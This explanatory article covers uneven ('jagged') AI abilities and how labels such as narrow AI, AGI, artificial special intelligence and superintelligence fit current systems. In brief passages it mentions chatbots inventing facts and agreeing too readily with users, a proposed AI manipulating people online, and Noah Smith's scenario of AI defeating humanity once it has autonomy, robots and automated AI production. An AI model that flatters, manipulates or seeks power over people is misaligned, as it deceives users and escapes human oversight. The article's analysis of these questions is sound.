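# Uneven AI Abilities and the Labels Narrow, General, Special and Superintelligent

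## Uneven AI ability and the terms used to describe it

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, jaggedness means that a system's abilities are uneven by human standards. A jagged system does well at work that most people find very hard and badly at things that most people find easy. The usual labels for AI, such as narrow AI, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, classify systems by the breadth and strength of their abilities. The leading systems of 2026 are hard to classify this way because they are extremely strong in some areas and oddly weak in others.

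Two publications from November 2026, four days apart, show how uneven AI ability is. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are spaced. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that Alpöge had help from Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof is correct. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), published on 24 November, presents a set of questions that people find easy. One comes with a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four,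 but several models from different companies get it wrong.

Kelly and colleagues contrast failures like this with the Riemann result. The contrast is real, but the two cases are not fully comparable. An expert produced the proof by working with an AI system and a program that rejects invalid steps, while the mug question goes to a model working alone, with one turn to answer. Much of the argument about uneven AI depends on distinctions like this, so the terms need to be used carefully.

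### Models, systems and tests

Most of the AI in this debate runs on language models. A language model is a neural network, a program that passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how these models are trained. The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and assigns a probability to each possible word. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next word more probable, and the process repeats over an enormous amount of text. Further training, much of it using people's choices between rival answers, enables the model to hold a conversation or write code. Many current models also accept images.

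The model is the trained network alone, while a system, such as ChatGPT, also includes the network's tools, its instructions and the software around it. The difference matters whenever someone reports a weakness, because a model that is poor at long multiplication may be part of a system that sends every calculation to a calculator. Users of that system never see the weakness, although the model still has it. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare models alone with people who have no tools. They admit that this is a simplification, since both normally have tools.

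A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. GSM-8K, for instance, consists of more than eight thousand word problems at elementary-school level. A score of 80% on a benchmark is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same questions.

Human baselines vary a lot in quality. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, has a baseline of 83.7% from nine people. Its makers wrote that this beat every model, the best of which had scored 81.9%, but they have since crossed the claim out. With only nine participants, a lead of under two points was weak evidence that people did better. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested only three people on visual puzzles such as counting tangled loops, but the gap was so large that the small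 sample hardly matters. The three people averaged 96.1%, and the weakest scored 94.1%, while the best of the six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%.

A capability profile lists a system's scores on different tasks or abilities separately, without averaging them. Morris and colleagues say the list can be based on cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as writing and coding, or what people use the models for. None of these choices is neutral. Categories from human psychology are few enough to read at a glance, but they may leave out skills that models have and people lack. Practical skills mean more to a buyer, but there are many more of them, with about 14,000 entries in one European catalogue.

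The peak of a profile is the system's best performance across the tasks on the list, and the floor is its worst, so both depend on which tasks are listed. A researcher who looks for easy questions that models get wrong will find a lower floor than one who samples easy questions at random. Kelly and colleagues took the first approach, building their exam from starter questions that at least one of five models had missed at least once in four tries. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how common they are. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a collection of 2,876 visual questions, instead follows the principle that the test-maker should establish what people can solve independently of how models perform. The models tested on it still show consistent weaknesses.

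Kelly and colleagues also use "floor" to mean reliability. A model that counts the mugs correctly three times out of four can do the task, but not reliably. A benchmark may miss this if it allows only one attempt or gives credit for the best of several.

### Where "jagged" and "spiky" came from

The observation that AI ability is uneven is much older than the word for it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that machines tend to be bad at what people find easy and good at some of what people find hard. Morris and colleagues summarise this idea, known as Moravec's paradox, as the finding that high-level reasoning needs rather little computation and low-level perception needs a great deal. The mug example fits the paradox, since small children can pick objects out of a scene without being taught.

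Other failures don't fit Moravec's paradox. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, could take on complex language tasks after seeing only a few examples, but it was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which people expected computers to do well. Language models thus have weak spots both in tasks that Moravec considered hard for computers and in tasks he considered easy for them, so a general word for unevenness became more useful than his paradox for describing them.

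The term "jagged" dates from September 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven co-authors released a working paper about an experiment with consultants. They proposed that AI creates a "jagged technological frontier". AI easily does the tasks inside this frontier, but other tasks that look about equally difficult lie outside it. A worker who judges tasks by how difficult they look will therefore trust the system with the wrong ones.

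On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers at OpenAI, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on social media. He said he had come up with it to describe the strange fact that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems but also fail at very silly ones. His example was from two days earlier, when a model had wrongly answered whether 9.11 or 9.9 is the bigger number. Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and twenty minutes later Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it before. O'Toole (2026) reconstructs the exchange in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and concludes that the paper probably inspired Karpathy. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, credits Karpathy with the coinage. These accounts are compatible because the two-word phrase seems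 to be his and the adjective is older.

The change of noun from "frontier" to "intelligence" did matter, though, because it turned a description of tasks into a description of the machine. It raised the question of what sort of intelligence the machine has, or whether it is intelligence at all, which the consultants' experiment did not need to settle.

"Spiky" means the same as "jagged", except that it may put more emphasis on the peaks. Nobody seems to have claimed credit for the term. Morris and colleagues write of "spikes and valleys" when discussing jaggedness. The jagged or spiky frontier is the boundary of what AI can do, pictured as an uneven line.

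### Uneven compared with whom?

People's abilities are uneven too. Someone may recognise an old friend from behind in a crowd but be unable to multiply two seven-digit numbers in their head. Nobody remarks on this because nearly everyone is the same. Karpathy allowed for this in 2024. In the passage that Metz quotes, he says that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, and he qualifies both claims with "by human standards".

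Morris and colleagues build the point into their definition. A model whose strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern counts as smooth, however bumpy that pattern is, and a model is jagged only so far as its pattern departs from the human one. Since individuals differ, they compare against groups. The arithmetic is short. Take the model's score on a task, x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by σ, the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's own scores spread:

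z = (x − μ) / σ

The result is the number of standard deviations the model stands above or below the average person on that task. Morris and colleagues cap this number, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result does not outweigh the others. Without the cap, the result could also become infinite for tasks that people cannot do at all.

The worked example uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, it scored 13.2 out of 15, against a human average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives a z-score of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, which gives a z-score of −1.02. The model's performance is jagged because the two z-scores are far apart. If people had also found the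 puzzles much harder than the competition, the same raw scores could have counted as smooth.

The AIME average in this example comes from people who qualified to sit the exam, so Morris and colleagues treat them as experts, while the puzzle average comes from a more ordinary group. If typical adults had sat both tests, most would have scored close to zero on the AIME. The model's mathematics score would then almost certainly have hit the cap of 3, and the gap between its two results would have grown from about three standard deviations to about four, with no change in the model itself. Any statement about how jagged a system is therefore needs to specify the tasks and the group of people used for comparison.

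Jaggedness is still real, and the human pattern matters in practice because people routinely use it to guess at abilities they haven't observed. Karpathy, as quoted by Metz, contrasts AI with the human brain, in which knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. Nobody would think to check whether a person who can follow a proof in number theory can also count mugs. The Yale Review applies the same argument to tests. In people, skill at one kind of problem often predicts skill at similar ones, but this fails for AI. It also notes that exams for humans carry hidden assumptions, such as that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. Passing the bar exam is decent evidence of a lawyer's untested abilities but weaker evidence of a model's, and researchers have to measure how much weaker.

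### Three questions in one argument

Disputes about jagged AI tend to run three questions together, and people who seem to disagree are often answering different ones.

How uneven the systems are has to be measured, and the results go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Metz reported that many of the weaknesses that Karpathy and others had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone, and the economist Alex Imas told him that the valleys "are closing". Another economist, Joshua Gans, said that "we don't always know where the gaps are". Both can be right, since the gaps may become fewer while those that remain are just as hard to predict.

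Whether such uneven ability counts as general intelligence depends partly on what the term means. The AI researcher François Chollet told Metz that AI "does not have general intelligence" but has many different skills. An opponent could accept every test result Chollet might cite and still answer that general intelligence is just enough different skills over a wide enough range. More test scores will not settle this disagreement unless the two sides first agree on what the scores would be evidence of. Morris and colleagues suggest one way to start, by treating generality as a measurable minimum level of ability. Part of the dispute then becomes a question about data, but someone still has to decide how high the minimum must be.

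People in this case agree about the theorem but differ over how to describe the event and whom to credit. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) noted that some people wondered whether the Riemann proof was the beginning of "advanced super intelligence". When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the same proof, they congratulated Alpöge and did not mention Claude.

This last question matters because the words people use can affect how they think about AI and how the law treats it. According to the Yale Review, in the 1950s John McCarthy wanted to call the field "artificial intelligence", while Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing". McCarthy's name encourages people to picture an individual mind, and an IQ test seems natural for a mind but not for a library. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has defended training AI on copyrighted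 books with a similar picture, comparing it to a person who reads textbooks and then creates new knowledge. Regulators may also treat a tool quite differently from an agent that might escape control.

So answering one of these questions doesn't settle the next. For example, someone could believe that today's systems are generally intelligent and still avoid saying "artificial general intelligence" in public, because most listeners would expect such a machine to be able to count the mugs.

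## The competing labels and what each requires

The standard labels for AI are older than the systems they are now used to describe. In 1965, when I. J. Good wrote about machines cleverer than any person, and in 2005, when Ray Kurzweil wrote about narrow AI, no program could help prove a famous conjecture yet fail to count mugs. Several people have since proposed labels for systems with such uneven abilities. A label is useful only if someone can say what a system would have to do to qualify for it, and some of these labels have much clearer requirements than others.

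### Narrow AI

Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, described narrow AI as AI that "performs a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence", at human level or better. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote this passage along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 observation that bats are better than people at interpreting sonar and calculators are better at arithmetic.

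A system can be extremely good at something and still be narrow. Giving it a task outside its intended function shows whether it is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine holding a chessboard in front of a self-driving car's camera. The car couldn't submit a legal move, and the best chess program couldn't find its way to city hall.

It is less clear how many tasks a system must handle before it stops being narrow. Kurzweil expected AI to broaden gradually, which suggests that there is no sharp boundary, but today's leading models are no longer narrow wherever the line is drawn. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture can at least process the question and the picture and give a number, while a chess program cannot take in the question at all. A system must also do reasonably well at many different things, since a program that gave random answers could accept any question too.

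### Superintelligence in the standard sense

I. J. Good, a mathematician and colleague of Alan Turing, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Taken literally, this definition excludes any machine that even one person can keep up with in even one intellectual activity.

Good then argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". This step relies only on the machine's ability to design machines. A machine that was far better than any engineer at designing AI but very bad at counting mugs might start the same process without meeting Good's definition.

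Bostrom's definition, now the usual one, is slightly looser. A superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" permits a few exceptions and "of interest" rules out trivia, but neither term is quantified. Anyone applying the definition has to list the domains, compare the system with people in each, and decide how many exceptions are too many. The result can depend on how they divide the domains. If a system is far ahead of people in everything except counting objects in pictures, it might still be ahead in vision as a whole when counting is treated as a small part of vision, but it has an exception when counting is listed as a separate domain.

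### Artificial general intelligence

AGI has no agreed definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing definitions by two choices. One is whether the AI must already be able to do the tasks or must be able to learn them. The other is which tasks count: all tasks, important tasks, tasks humans can do, or only important tasks humans can do. These choices give eight possible combinations, so people understandably disagree about whether AGI already exists.

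OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is unusual because it is based on economic results instead of mental abilities. It also allows a lot of unevenness, because a system could qualify while being useless at a large minority of jobs and at anything nobody pays for. "Most" is hard to measure because it could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages, and these could give different answers. Goldfeder and colleagues object that an evaluator would need an ever-growing set of tests to cover all economically valuable work.

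Definitions of AGI based on mental abilities differ in small details of wording that matter for systems with uneven abilities. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that AGI is AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". A system with a few persistent weaknesses could meet the first definition and fail the second. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score AI systems against it.

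Other definitions are about learning. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it already knows and how much experience it has had. To test this, a researcher would give the system an unfamiliar task and see how much practice it needed. A model could have thousands of skills and still do badly on this measure if each one took a huge amount of training. This helps explain how Chollet can accept that AI has many skills but deny that it has general intelligence.

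### The Levels of AGI grid

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a grid that has levels of performance as rows and breadth as columns. A narrow system works on a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one works on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

The first of the six rows, Level 0, is no AI. Level 1, "Emerging", is about equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. The next three levels use percentiles of skilled adults: the 50th for "Competent", the 90th for "Expert" and the 99th for "Virtuoso". Level 5, "Superhuman", means better than everyone. Limiting the comparison to skilled adults makes the percentiles harder to reach, since a translation system has to compete with people who can translate.

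The grid has a cell for systems that are both superhuman and narrow, where the 2023 paper put AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Only the cell for superhuman general AI corresponds to superintelligence. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid's row for Level 4, which lists the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as narrow systems and has no general systems yet.

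An uneven general system is harder to place. In the general column, a system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may be far better on some. The 2023 paper therefore rated ChatGPT "Emerging" overall, even though it was already "Competent" at tasks like writing short essays. This rule is reasonable, but it hides a system's best and worst results. Listing a general model's mathematics separately in the narrow column would show its strongest ability, but that column was meant for systems that do only one kind of thing.

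Google researchers returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which says that a lack of empirical grounding still makes progress hard to communicate. The paper proposes a list of the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI system should be able to match. Reporting results for each aspect separately could show weaknesses that a single level hides.

### Artificial special intelligence

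Frank Emmert-Streib, a data scientist, proposed a different restriction in 2024. He concluded that ChatGPT couldn't become AGI without major changes, and suggested a more modest target called artificial special intelligence. This would be an agent that can do any intellectual task a human can do, provided the task involves only text. He considered the name "artificial text intelligence", which would have been clearer, but preferred one that paralleled "artificial general intelligence".

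His argument starts from the perception-action cycle, a model of how animals and robots interact with their surroundings. An agent perceives something, processes it in light of its goals and internal state, and acts. The action affects the environment, and the cycle repeats when the agent perceives the new situation. In reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, the agent also receives a reward that depends on how good its action was.

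According to Emmert-Streib, the ChatGPT of the time fell short of this in three ways. It couldn't act on its environment, because its answers had no direct effect on anything. It had no policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. And its environment consisted only of text. He thought engineers could fix the first two problems. He accepted the third as a property of the environment, and it is what makes the intelligence "special". A text environment even has advantages for research, because an agent in it needs no body or sensors. Researchers can avoid the approximations that robotics requires while still working with real writing that people exchange.

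To turn ChatGPT into an agent of this kind, Emmert-Streib suggested having the system collect new text for itself, receive rewards, choose actions with a policy, and write its output back into the world of text. The last step worried him, because a system that could publish freely might spread misinformation or manipulate people on social media. He therefore described two safer designs. In one, users give the system private documents, but it cannot act on the outside world. In the other, it acts only through a gate that blocks some of its actions.

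His example has four gates, each adding a restriction to those before it. The system must be polite, then politically correct, then limited to falsifiable statements, and finally limited to medicine. Replacing medicine with economics would produce another artificial special intelligence.

These examples fit the definition awkwardly, because a system allowed to discuss only medicine does not do every text task a person can. But the definition is about what an agent is capable of, so the system may still qualify if the gate only hides its full ability. A tester would then have to open the gate to find out whether it does.

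The definition of artificial special intelligence doesn't cover images, sound or movement, and it has no category for performance above the human level. More importantly, it doesn't describe uneven systems, because it requires a system to do everything a human can do in text. That is as demanding as the strictest definitions of AGI. The model that put 9.11 and 9.9 in the wrong order in 2024 would have failed, although the question was pure text. Jagged systems are close to the opposite of what the definition requires, since they cover broad subject matter and have sub-human weak spots throughout it.

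Current systems don't fit the restriction either, because many take in images and use tools to act. The economics writer Noah Smith, in an essay that Asia Times republished, quotes an account of a project that connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model proposed experiments, the laboratory ran them, and the model used the results to choose what to try next. This complete perception-action cycle had effects well outside text, cutting the cost of producing a protein by 40%. A researcher could still test only the text abilities of such a system against Emmert-Streib's definition, but that test would miss the mug question, which includes a picture.

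### Savant AI and "Jagged AGI"

Other authors made unevenness part of the definition. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) calls today's language models "savant systems" because they have extreme abilities compared with people and also serious deficits. Her argument depends on separating two ideas that the term AGI tends to merge. A general intelligence, in her usage, combines information from different senses and subjects and responds flexibly to new situations, as dogs and octopuses do. "Strict AGI" is a system that behaves just like a normal human on cognitive tasks.

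Schneider thinks chatbots are already general intelligences but not strict AGI. They can draft a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also make up facts, agree too readily with users and sometimes behave erratically. She doubts they will ever become strict AGI, because even if developers removed every weakness, they would have no reason to reduce the strengths to human level just to meet a definition. So AI could go from savant to superintelligent without being human-like in between. She calls both savant and superintelligent systems "hyperintelligent", so on her terms hyperintelligence already exists but superintelligence does not.

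A savant system must therefore be general, far above people in at least one area, and deficient in ways that normal adults usually aren't. Chilson and Schwitzgebel introduce savant systems as superhuman in restricted applications and far below humans elsewhere. That description leaves out generality, so it would also fit a chess computer. Schneider explicitly contrasts her savants with chess programs.

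Her evidence for the other two parts is mixed. No person can find ten quotations in milliseconds, but search engines did similar things long before chatbots. She lists biased output as a deficit, though she accepts that people are also biased, in different ways. To apply the label rigorously, a tester would need human baselines for particular tasks, not a general list of strengths and faults.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that the name recalls savant syndrome, a concept many autistic people object to because of the stereotypes attached to it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer "strange intelligence", which covers any intelligence with an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

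Mollick, who co-wrote the "jagged frontier" paper, suggested "Jagged AGI" in April 2025 with OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 in mind. He said he didn't know whether they were AGI, given the disputes over the term. A Jagged AGI is superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but so unreliable that it often takes human expertise to find out where it works. Whether a system qualifies depends in large part on the people around it. The same model could qualify in an office that had reorganised its work around it and seem like a gadget in one that hadn't, so benchmark scores alone can't settle the question.

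### Noah Smith's claim that superintelligence is already here

Smith calls much the same combination of abilities superintelligence. He argues that ordinary computers had superhuman speed and memory long before language models. In the 1970s mathematicians used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem by checking a very large number of cases. People didn't call such machines intelligent because their abilities were so narrow. Language models then added roughly human-level language, pattern recognition and reasoning. A system with both sets of abilities can take in a whole scientific literature in minutes or be an expert in many subjects at once, which no human can do. Smith thinks language models may have been only the "last mile" on the way to superhuman intelligence.

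Smith accepts that AI is jagged, but he thinks humans are too. Chimpanzees have better working memories than people and his rabbit is better at telling sounds apart, yet nobody concludes that humans aren't truly intelligent. He suggests that AI may never be much better than thoughtful people at judgement or taste, and compares it with the mathematician Terence Tao, who is extraordinary at mathematics but would probably sound like a fairly smart, normal person when recommending a restaurant.

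Smith thus requires a system to be "good enough" at the things that used to be uniquely human, and also to do mental tasks that no human can. This is a much weaker condition than Bostrom's, which requires a system that "greatly exceeds" human performance in virtually all domains. Schneider could accept almost every fact in Smith's essay and still call such a system a savant.

Smith lowers the bar because he is interested in which species or machine controls the planet, and people took control from the other animals without being better at everything. That is a good reason if the label is meant to warn about power. But Smith doesn't think current systems have that power yet. He bets that AI could defeat humanity if it also had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of the industry that produces AI. So by his account, a system can be superintelligent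 and still lack what it needs to take over.

Smith's readers were divided. One who had studied algebra and number theory agreed that AI could find links between distant areas of mathematics, because no single person can now keep up with the whole subject. A theoretical physicist agreed "100%", and said he had spent a few months on a project that GPT-5.2 had helped him to code and analyse. Another reader thought this example showed the reverse, because a really superintelligent system could have done the physicist's job without him. That objection is strong if superintelligence means that AI can replace people entirely. Smith never required that, so the objection doesn't refute him, but it does show that he uses the word differently from many of his readers.

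### Superintelligence in a single field

Microsoft uses "medical superintelligence" for AI that exceeds doctors at diagnosis and other clinical reasoning by combining a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth. It supports the idea with a study in which its system beat physicians on simulated cases. Bostrom's definition rules out a superintelligence limited to one field. In the Levels of AGI grid, such a system would count as superhuman narrow AI, but only if it beat every doctor and not just the ones in the study.

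The label is easier to defend as a description of what the system is used for than of what it is. Microsoft's diagnostic system directs general-purpose language models, which can also write poems or code. The word "medical" describes the system's purpose without implying that the underlying models can do only medicine. The claim is also easier to check than most of the others here, because a tester only needs to compare the system with doctors on medical work.

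### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, want to drop the word "general". They argue that human intelligence looks general only because people can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, plays poorly by the standards of a modern computer.

Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. Both claims could be true, because the first is about generality in principle and the second is about generality in practice.

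The proposed replacement label, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, refers to a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. The measure is how quickly the system learns new skills. An uneven system could qualify, since it doesn't have to be good at everything now. For example, a model that miscounts mugs could qualify if it could quickly learn to count them better than people do, but not if every attempt to train it to do so failed.

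One argument for specialisation is the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm is better than the others when averaged over all possible problems. This counts against a machine that is good at everything, but few people are trying to build one. The problems people care about have a lot in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several related tasks together can help with each. Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds laundry. However, Claude is a general assistant, and Yates reports that it helped Alpöge with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A specialised system might have done even better, but Claude's breadth didn't prevent it from being very good at mathematics.

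The new definition also has some of the faults its proposers find in the old ones. They criticise OpenAI's condition because nobody can test an endless list of tasks, but their own condition covers any task humans can do. Measuring how fast a system learns still means choosing which tasks to give it. They don't say how fast is fast enough, whether to count hours, examples or energy, or what makes a task useful.

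### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

*Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order President Donald Trump signed on 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term came into use. When Trump first suggested the name, Croxton noted in *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that it was already a technical term with another meaning.

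Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever existing federal law calls artificial intelligence. The law's definition covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It does not require a system to match people at any task, so a chess program or a spam filter would seem to qualify.

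That could change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, and *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) calculated the deadline as 28 November. But the draft would only be a proposal, and the old definition applies until Congress passes a new one.

The two vocabularies are now used side by side. Giella found that agencies mostly comply, but a State Department page calls one programme the department's main effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, says Congress will not use "SI" unless it means a frontier language model close to, or past, the high bar of superintelligence. Lieu does set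 a condition for using the label, although "close to" is vague.

The difference could matter in legislation. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Such a ban would cover a kind of system that most people think does not exist yet if the word is used in its technical sense, but it would outlaw software already in use, such as spam filters, if the word is used in the executive order's sense.

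### The labels side by side

The table gives each label's condition and the amount of unevenness that the condition permits.

| Label | Condition | Unevenness permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI (Kurzweil, Bostrom) | Performs a specific function and little else, at any level of skill | Unlimited outside the function |
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Far surpasses the cleverest people in all intellectual activities | No weak spots by human standards |
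| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest | A few exceptions |
| AGI (OpenAI) | Works with high autonomy and outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Weak spots in a minority of that work and in anything without economic value |
| Levels of AGI (Google DeepMind) | Reaches a stated level against skilled adults, either on a defined task or on most cognitive tasks | Any peaks, and weak spots in a minority of tasks |
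| Strict AGI (Schneider) | Behaves like a normal human on cognitive tasks | Only the human pattern |
| Artificial special intelligence (Emmert-Streib) | Does any intellectual task a human can do with text | No weak spots within text |
| Savant AI (Schneider) | Is general, far above humans in some areas and seriously deficient in others | Required |
| Jagged AGI (Mollick) | Is superhuman in enough areas to change work and life, but often needs human experts to find its limits | Required |
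| Superintelligence (Smith) | Is good enough at language and reasoning, and does mental tasks no human can | Weak spots, if the basic abilities are good enough |
| Medical superintelligence (Microsoft) | Exceeds doctors at clinical reasoning | Unlimited outside medicine |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Can learn to exceed humans at any human task, and can learn useful tasks beyond the human range | Weak spots that further learning can remove |
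| Super Intelligence (US government) | Meets the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence | Unlimited |

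## Arguments over whether an uneven system can be generally intelligent

A system with weak spots can meet some definitions of AGI, but that doesn't settle whether it is generally intelligent.

### The case that general intelligence is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment invited by the journal Nature, that current language models are generally intelligent. They start from a common informal definition, which says that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They see a problem with this wording, which Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, sums up as "which human?" One person speaks Finnish and another reads X-rays, but nobody can do almost everything that some human can do, so no actual person would meet a standard that combined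 the abilities of all experts.

Chen and colleagues require a generally intelligent system to have both breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in those domains, not just producing superficial work. Johnson, who described their article for the University of California, writes that they don't require the system to be perfect, master every task, work the way a brain does or surpass humans.

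They set no exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes their argument that people can recognise clear cases without a sharp boundary. For example, humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it despite being superhuman at arithmetic.

Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages and tries to tell a machine from a person. In March 2025 another group at the same university found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the real people as human. The expert level includes gold-medal olympiad results and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading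 models have reached the first two levels. The highest level is revolutionary scientific discovery, which it would be unfair to require of a machine because hardly any humans achieve it.

Their answer to unevenness is that individual people are uneven too. Nobody expects a physicist to match Einstein, and no human can control eight arms independently as an octopus does. But few or no people have these abilities, whereas nearly every adult can count mugs. Their example of Stephen Hawking is closer, since he couldn't do many things that most people can and was no less intelligent for it. Blind people can't count the mugs in a photograph either, and nobody doubts that they have general intelligence, so lacking one ordinary ability can't be enough to rule it out. The comparison isn't perfect, because blind people know they can't see the picture, while the models that got the mug question wrong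 gave a number anyway. Duraisamy, who admires the article, would put "jagged" in the name for this reason and thinks AGI without the qualifier is close but not here.

Chen and colleagues cite Hawking in reply to critics who think general intelligence needs a body. They add that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and they see the demand for a body as an anthropocentric bias. In the comments at Daily Nous, Daniel Story objected that Chen and colleagues' own starting definition was about the tasks humans can do, some of which involve moving. Will Conner thought they had swapped "general intelligence" for "intelligence" in the alien example, since the alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

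The article does use its terms loosely. Chen and colleagues could meet these objections by dropping the informal definition and keeping only breadth and depth, but this would weaken their conclusion. They could still claim that language models have general intelligence, as people do, but not that the models can do almost everything people can, which is what Hassabis and many others mean by AGI.

Conner also suggested that general intelligence may require a system to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them. Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't set their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent if it answered accurately whenever someone asked. The comparison is persuasive if intelligence is about giving good answers, but it mostly restates the disagreement because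 it won't persuade anyone who thinks intelligence is about coping with new situations.

Models also make things up, which Chen and colleagues compare to people's false memories. Elisa Freschi replied that the models' mistakes can be of a completely different kind from human ones. Another commenter said that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where their knowledge runs out, while a language model's errors are unpredictable. David Duffy compared the models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and said that such people can still be generally intelligent. That seems right for any single deficit, but a person with a severe memory disorder who also couldn't count objects, judge their own confidence or learn a new routine would be a much less clear case.

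The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects judging intelligence by behaviour. He argues that an enormous look-up table could in principle hold a good reply to every possible typed message, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He accepts that people infer one another's intelligence from behaviour, but says they rely on background knowledge to do so. Similarly, a quick look is enough to identify a piece of fruit in a shop, unless you know that someone has been making convincing fakes. His objection applies equally to systems without weak spots, since the table would have none and still not be intelligent.

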